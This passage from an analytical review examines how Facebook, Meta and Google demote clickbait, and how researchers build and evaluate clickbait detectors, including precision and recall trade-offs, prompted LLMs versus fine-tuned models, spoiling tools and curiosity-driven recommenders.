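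This is good evidence that publishers respond to changes in ranking, as the model of competing creators assumes. But Garz and Szucs counted political news, not clickbait headlines, and their estimate does not separate the August update from the one in December, which also aimed to promote good journalism.

Comparing traffic before and after each change is misleading because traffic was already falling. According to Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, Facebook sent much less traffic to Upworthy and Elite Daily in January 2014 than in December 2013, months before it introduced the time signal. Ingram (2016) reports in *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits* that traffic from Facebook to leading US news publishers was falling at double-digit rates before the phrase filter arrived. Facebook had recently begun to favour people's posts about their own lives over links to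 news.

To get around this problem, Chiou and Tucker used Twitter as a comparison when they studied Facebook's December 2017 demotion of engagement bait. Across 136 news sites, visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to visits from Twitter. Newer sites lost more, and there was some evidence that sites skilled at attracting search traffic recovered sooner.

The 14% estimate is weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Chiou and Tucker also compared November with October, before the change, to check for an earlier trend. That comparison implies a fall of about 20%, larger than the supposed effect but too imprecise to be statistically significant. The study also concerns requests for likes and shares, not headlines that withhold information or exaggerate.

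Facebook did not extend its phrase filter to Dutch until July 2018, so earlier data from the Netherlands show what happened without it. In *The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook*, Burger, Kanhai and colleagues (2019) counted interactions with Dutch Pages that posted shareable clickbait for money. From 2013 to 2017, these posts drew more total interactions than mainstream news, and from the start of 2016 they also drew more per post. If Facebook used its 2014 signals in the Netherlands, they did not stop this growth. Determining whether the filter made a difference for English-language Pages would require an equivalent count.

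Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes a study that found news headlines have become more like clickbait over the long term, using data from four international news outlets and about 30 million other headlines. The trend does not prove that the demotions failed, because headlines might have changed even more without them, and publishers also write for search engines, other platforms and their own front pages.

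### Current rules and the cancelled-click check

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still demotes clickbait. Meta's *Clickbait Links* covers posts that lure people into clicking by misleading them about what to expect from an article. It lists methods such as withholding information, using phrases such as "You'll never guess", and using formatting such as all capital letters or too many exclamation marks. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says that such demotions apply in everyone's feed, though their strength can depend on the poster's record and the system's confidence in its prediction.

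In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen of its guidelines on demotion but kept the one on clickbait links, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. The removed guidelines included those on sensationalist health content and on "Click-Gap", a measure of whether a site gets far more clicks from Facebook than expected from its standing elsewhere on the web.

Google (2026) announced in February that an update to Discover, a feed that recommends articles without users searching for them, would reduce "sensational content and clickbait". Search Engine Land (2026) reported that this was the first update Google had announced for Discover alone. It took 21 days to reach English-language users in the United States, and Google planned to extend it to all countries and languages. Google said its tests showed that people found the updated Discover more useful and worthwhile, but the announcement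 did not define clickbait, explain how Google detects it or give any figures.

Clickbait was common on Discover in Spain. In *Clickbait on Google Discover*, López-Munuera, Lopezosa and Guallar (2025) analysed 300 headlines collected in June 2025 and classed 44% of those in Discover as clickbait, compared with 2% on the mobile front pages of the two most-read Spanish news sites. Part of this gap may arise because Discover can also draw on more sensational publishers.

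News companies also use behaviour after the click to check their ranking systems. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Japan's most popular news app, where low-quality articles often had high click-through rates but readers were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to some users, advertisers made more sales.

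Holzleitner and colleagues ran an experiment with about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten from November 2023 to January 2024. Aftenposten ranked most of its front page by popularity, recency and past click-through rate. For half of the subscribers, a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20% of the ranking score. The click-through rate in this group was 0.601, over 14% higher than the 0.524 in the other group.

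Clickbait could produce a difference like that too, so the researchers also counted cancelled clicks, in which a reader scrolled through less than 10% of an article or spent five seconds or less on it. These made up 1.5% of clicks in both groups. Readers with personalised rankings spent slightly longer on each article they opened, 105 seconds compared with 103 in the other group.

Most of the rise in click-through rate came from people seeing fewer articles. Each reader in the personalised group clicked only 1.2% more often but saw 11.7% fewer articles in the feed, which suggests that people found something to read sooner.

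The steady rate shows that personalisation did not lead readers to abandon more articles immediately, but Holzleitner and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results rule out a clickbait effect from the personalised recommendations. Editors had chosen the pool of articles for both groups, and both rankings still relied mainly on popularity and past clicks. Readers who spent a minute looking for the name that a headline left out, found it and regretted the click would not affect this rate.

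## Detecting clickbait from its wording

Researchers outside the platforms have also built programs that detect clickbait, mostly from its wording, as Facebook's phrase filter did. The programs take a headline, sometimes with the article or a picture, and return a label or a score for how strongly the headline baits readers. They learn what counts as clickbait from examples labeled by people, so their results reflect those people's idea of it.

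### How people label headlines

The first public datasets appeared in 2016 and held between about 2,400 and 15,000 English headlines or tweets, each labeled as clickbait or not. In *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, Potthast and Hagen (2018) argued that a yes-or-no label was too crude, because every post with a link is meant to get clicks to some extent. Their team collected 38,517 tweets by 27 large news publishers and paid five online workers per tweet to grade it as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting.

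The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.21 for the four grades and 0.36 after the team merged them into two. Trained experts reached only 0.35 on an earlier collection, so careless work is not the main explanation for the disagreement.

Thirteen teams submitted programs to the Challenge that predicted each tweet's average grade on a scale from 0 to 1. The best program was typically off by about 0.18. A program that gave every tweet the overall average grade would have been off by about 0.27.

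*What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek et al., 2025) presents CLIC, a dataset of Croatian headlines from 30 news sites, covering 2000 to 2024. Five volunteers judged each headline, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.53. The paper counts 1,536 of the 2,907 headlines as clickbait, slightly more than half, though its abstract describes the share as nearly half. The share stayed close to half throughout this period, which began before social media feeds existed, but with only about 120 headlines per year, the study could have missed a moderate rise.

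The Croatian volunteers saw only the headlines, but annotators in several earlier projects were also given the articles. A sensational headline that the article fully supports may therefore count as clickbait in one dataset and not in another. This is one reason a detector's score on one dataset may not carry over to the next. Another is that datasets draw on different publishers. If most of the clickbait examples come from a few viral sites, a program can score well by recognising their house style.

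Potthast and Hagen note that early detectors had F1 scores (explained below) of about 0.75 on some datasets and 0.95 on others, and they distrust both figures because of flaws in the data. Rony, Hassan and Yousuf used one of the detectors that scored near 0.95 to count clickbait on Facebook, so their count may be less accurate than that score suggests.

### Three ways to classify a headline

One of Potthast and Hagen's example tweets reads "Google is the second most powerful brand in the world. See who's first". It leaves out the name of the top brand. Some detectors also examine images, because an attached picture of that brand's logo would supply the missing name.

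The oldest method counts features of the wording. *Click It or Leave It* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 such features, which it calls informativeness measures, including superlatives, numerals, readability and words such as "you". The Google headline has a superlative but no "you", digits or exclamation mark, so a program that relied on these counts alone might well miss it.

Other counts might help detect clickbait. In the Croatian headlines, determiners (words such as "this") were 2.3 times as frequent in clickbait as in other headlines, and pronouns 1.9 times. Names were 1.5 times as frequent in the other headlines. A writer who withholds a name has to replace it, usually with "this" or "he".

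The second method fine-tunes a language model. A model such as BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text, then trains on labelled headlines. Because it represents each word based on the words around it, it can learn that "See who's first" after a ranking with a gap indicates a withheld answer, even if no headline in its training data was about brands.

The third method asks a large language model whether a headline is clickbait, sometimes with a definition or a few labelled examples. It needs little or no labelled data. However, the model has been given few or none of the annotators' decisions, so it may apply a different threshold for clickbait than they did.

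### Precision, recall and F1

The share of headlines a detector labels correctly can be misleading. One program in the 2017 Challenge labeled about 76% of the tweets correctly but found only about 1% of the clickbait. It could get that many right because most of the tweets were not clickbait. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017) reports that the main training set had about three other posts for every clickbait post.

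Researchers therefore report two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged headlines that are clickbait, and recall is the share of all clickbait that the program flags. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) built a clickbait detector into a browser extension and report its error counts in *ClickGuard*. The first column below shows the results of their test, in which half of the headlines were clickbait. The second applies the same error rates to a hypothetical feed in which a tenth are clickbait, assuming the platform demotes every headline the detector flags.

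| | ClickGuard's test | Invented feed |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 1,993 | 1,000 |
| Honest headlines | 2,007 | 9,000 |
| Clickbait flagged | 1,785 | 896 |
| Honest headlines flagged | 150 | 673 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The detector wrongly flags 7.5% of honest headlines in both columns. In the feed, honest headlines are so numerous that they make up 43% of those the platform demotes. A platform could flag only the headlines with the highest scores, which would spare more honest publishers but let more clickbait through.

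The proportion of clickbait in the test set also complicates comparisons over time. The best program in the 2017 Challenge had an F1 of 0.68, and ClickGuard's detector has 0.91. If a quarter of the headlines were clickbait, as in the Challenge, ClickGuard's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.84. Part of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore comes from testing on a higher proportion of clickbait.

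### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies compared large language models given only instructions or a few examples with detectors trained on labelled headlines. In all three, the trained detector had the higher F1 score.

| Headlines | Best trained detector | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian news (CLIC) | 0.78 | 0.25–0.73 |
| News headlines rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.40–0.47 |
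| Combined English datasets | 0.91 | 0.71–0.84 |

The best detector for Croatian was BERTić, a fairly small model trained on text in Croatian and related languages. Its lead over the best prompted model is uncertain because the test set, a tenth of the dataset, had only about 290 headlines. Most of the prompts did no better than the F1 of 0.69 that a program would get by calling every headline in the dataset clickbait.

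More detailed prompts did not always improve detection. When Anđelić and colleagues added a definition of clickbait to their basic English prompt, GPT-4.1's F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.43. Perhaps the definition was stricter than the volunteers' idea of clickbait.

The prompted models' repeated errors show the limits of judging headlines by tone. The models flagged as clickbait an honest headline announcing "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach" (in translation) and another reporting that five American soldiers had died in Iraq within 24 hours. They missed clickbait that withheld the essential facts in a calm, serious tone.

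In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that also identifies the tactic a headline uses. They listed ten tactics, including curiosity gaps, exaggeration, direct appeals to the reader and unfinished stories. They then had GPT-4o rewrite real headlines with chosen tactics, so they knew which tactic each rewritten headline was meant to contain. For example, "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump" became "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?"

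This design saves a lot of labelling, but it weakens the detection result. GPT-4o wrote all the clickbait and none of the original headlines, so the fine-tuned BERT model may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style. The comparison with prompted models is also doubtful. BERT's reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a test set that is about half clickbait, while the prompted models' figures fit one that is 11% to 16% clickbait. Either the test sets differed or the researchers calculated the scores differently.

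Michaluk and colleagues used an OpenAI language model to turn each headline in the combined English datasets into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trained on these numbers reached an F1 of 0.86. Adding the 15 informativeness measures raised it to 0.91, and the measures alone reached 0.82. Simple counts evidently contain information that the language model's numbers do not capture well. But some of the headlines came from viral sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy, and one dataset's collection method is undocumented, so house style may have raised the scores here too.

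The two methods can also work together. *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy* (2026) uses language models' tendency to agree with whatever view they are given. It has them generate reasoning for opposing stances on a headline, then trains a detector with that reasoning. The detector outperformed both prompted models and small fine-tuned ones.

The strongest general models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these three comparisons, so the advantage of trained detectors may have shrunk. Disagreement among annotators still limits the measured accuracy of any model. When annotators split three to two over a headline, a detector that gives the minority's label counts as wrong.

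### Spoiling

A program can supply the information a headline withholds instead of demoting the headline. Researchers call this spoiling. For the Google headline, the spoiler would be the name of the top brand. The main dataset has about 4,000 posts, many from social media accounts run to expose clickbait, such as "Saved You a Click". Some of the spoilers are copied word for word from the article, and others are in people's own words.

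ClickGuard marks suspicious headlines on search and news pages. Once the user opens an article, it shows the probability that the headline is clickbait and a summary of one or two sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. Michaluk and colleagues do not report how often these summaries contain the fact that the headline withheld. A summary of the whole article could easily leave it out, especially if the headline was about a minor detail. Because the summary appears after the click, it saves reading time but does not stop the publisher from gaining a visit.

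When a detector wrongly flags an honest article, spoiling does less damage than demotion because the article only gets an unnecessary summary. Spoiling could also weaken the incentive to write clickbait if readers saw the spoiler before clicking. Potthast and Hagen expected detectors in browsers to have a similar effect, because clickbait becomes less effective as more people opt out of it. Honest publishers might also lose visits from readers who are satisfied with the summary.

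### Whether the wording draws clicks

A detector can match its annotators' labels perfectly and still flag wording that has little effect on readers. The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, which showed visitors randomly assigned headlines for the same story, so a reliable difference in clicks must come from the headline.

Researchers found that negative language attracted clicks throughout their data from 2012 to 2015, according to PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests*. But a headline can be negative without withholding information or exaggerating, as "Five soldiers killed" is, so some of the wording that attracts clicks is not clickbait.

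Robertson, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that people clicked on Upworthy's stories less over time, and suggested that the site's tactics worked best while they were new. That explanation is plausible but much less certain than the test results, because Upworthy randomised headlines within each test and not across years. Changes in its audience or stories could also explain the decline.

Withholding more information does not always bring more clicks. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) cites research in which engagement followed a curve as headlines became more concrete, which implies that a headline can be too vague as well as too explicit. This fits the idea that people must know something about a subject before they notice what they don't know. The headlines with the highest clickbait scores may therefore not get the most clicks.

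### Whether the wording harms readers

A single label also covers headlines that do different amounts of harm. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* distinguishes deceptive clickbait, which has little to do with the story, from clickbait that arouses curiosity and then satisfies it. A detector that reads only the headline cannot reliably tell them apart.

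Clickbait wording may make readers trust a story less even when it is accurate. In *The clickbait paradox* (2026), Vijaykumar had 203 adults rate true and false mock social media posts, some of each in a clickbait style. Participants rated the clickbait-style posts as less truthful and less credible, and the difference was larger for true posts than for false ones. This may be because ratings for false posts were already low and had less room to fall.

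Participants also said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, particularly those in a clickbait style. People may not behave as they predict, however, and Rony and colleagues found that clickbait posts on Facebook generally drew more of these responses than other posts. The participants' answers do not conflict with the Upworthy tests, since a person can click on a headline without believing it or wanting to share it.

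The drop in stated engagement occurred mainly among people who scored higher on news literacy, while those who scored lower were more likely to find clickbait credible. *You won't believe it!* reports that people judged a clickbait headline's content to be truer if they had seen the headline before, although the effect was smaller than for ordinary statements. A feed that repeatedly shows a misleading headline may therefore mislead people who never click on it.

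### A recommender that aims at curiosity

If curiosity itself were the problem, a system that deliberately aroused it should leave people watching less of what they clicked on. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, built such a system for a large video platform in Asia. It estimates a viewer's curiosity about a video from what that viewer has already watched:

curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² ÷ 2σ²)

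The distance between the video and the viewer's current knowledge is g, and f, between 0 and 1, measures how much similar material the viewer has watched. τ is the size of gap the viewer has recently become used to, and σ sets how quickly curiosity fades on either side of its peak at g = τ(1 − f). If τ is 4, a viewer with f = 0.5 is most curious about videos at a distance of 2, and one with f = 0.8 about those at 0.8. When f is 0, curiosity is zero, because the viewer knows too little to notice that anything is missing.

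The platform tested the system for a month in 2021 on 516,201 viewers, some of whom kept the existing recommender. For every 100 recommendations, the new system produced 2.75 more clicks and 1.97 more finished videos. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. That increase is surprisingly large because videos averaged about three minutes, so the extra clicks would account for only about 0.08 minutes unless people chose much longer videos or watched far more of the videos they would have clicked on anyway.

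The rise in finished videos suggests that the extra clicks were not mostly on clickbait that people quickly abandoned. But Li and Tuzhilin did not measure how much the titles relied on clickbait or whether viewers were glad they had watched. They also did not report how often viewers finished videos under the old system, so it is unclear whether the share of clicks that led to a finished video rose or fell.

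Li and Tuzhilin's formula separates curiosity from bait only by assuming that a video's presentation does not affect curiosity, which Upworthy's tests make hard to accept. Li and Tuzhilin support the assumption with a survey in which two films that differed in popularity and framing aroused the same curiosity. But both films averaged about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so participants had hardly any curiosity for the framing to change. The system also combined the curiosity estimate with the platform's existing relevance score, which could still be high for a misleading title if people clicked on it.

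### How writers can evade a detector

A detector's label is also a proxy metric for whether a headline would mislead or disappoint its readers. As with Facebook's phrase filter, writers can get around the detector by changing only the wording. For example, the Google headline could become "Google takes second place in ranking of the world's most powerful brands", which sounds like ordinary news but still does not name the winner.

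Anđelić and colleagues warn that the patterns they found could help people write clickbait that evades detection. Nofar and colleagues say some creators already do this, and describe earlier research on clickbait disguised with harmless text or images. Detectors can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them. The Max Planck Society describes how news headlines have drifted towards clickbait, so features that used to be warning signs now also appear in ordinary news.

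Language models make it easier to evade detectors. GPT-4o wrote clickbait on request for the tactics benchmark, and *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* aims, as its title indicates, to make headlines more clickable without turning them into clickbait. A publisher can have a model rewrite a headline until it passes a detector, whether or not the article delivers what the headline promises.
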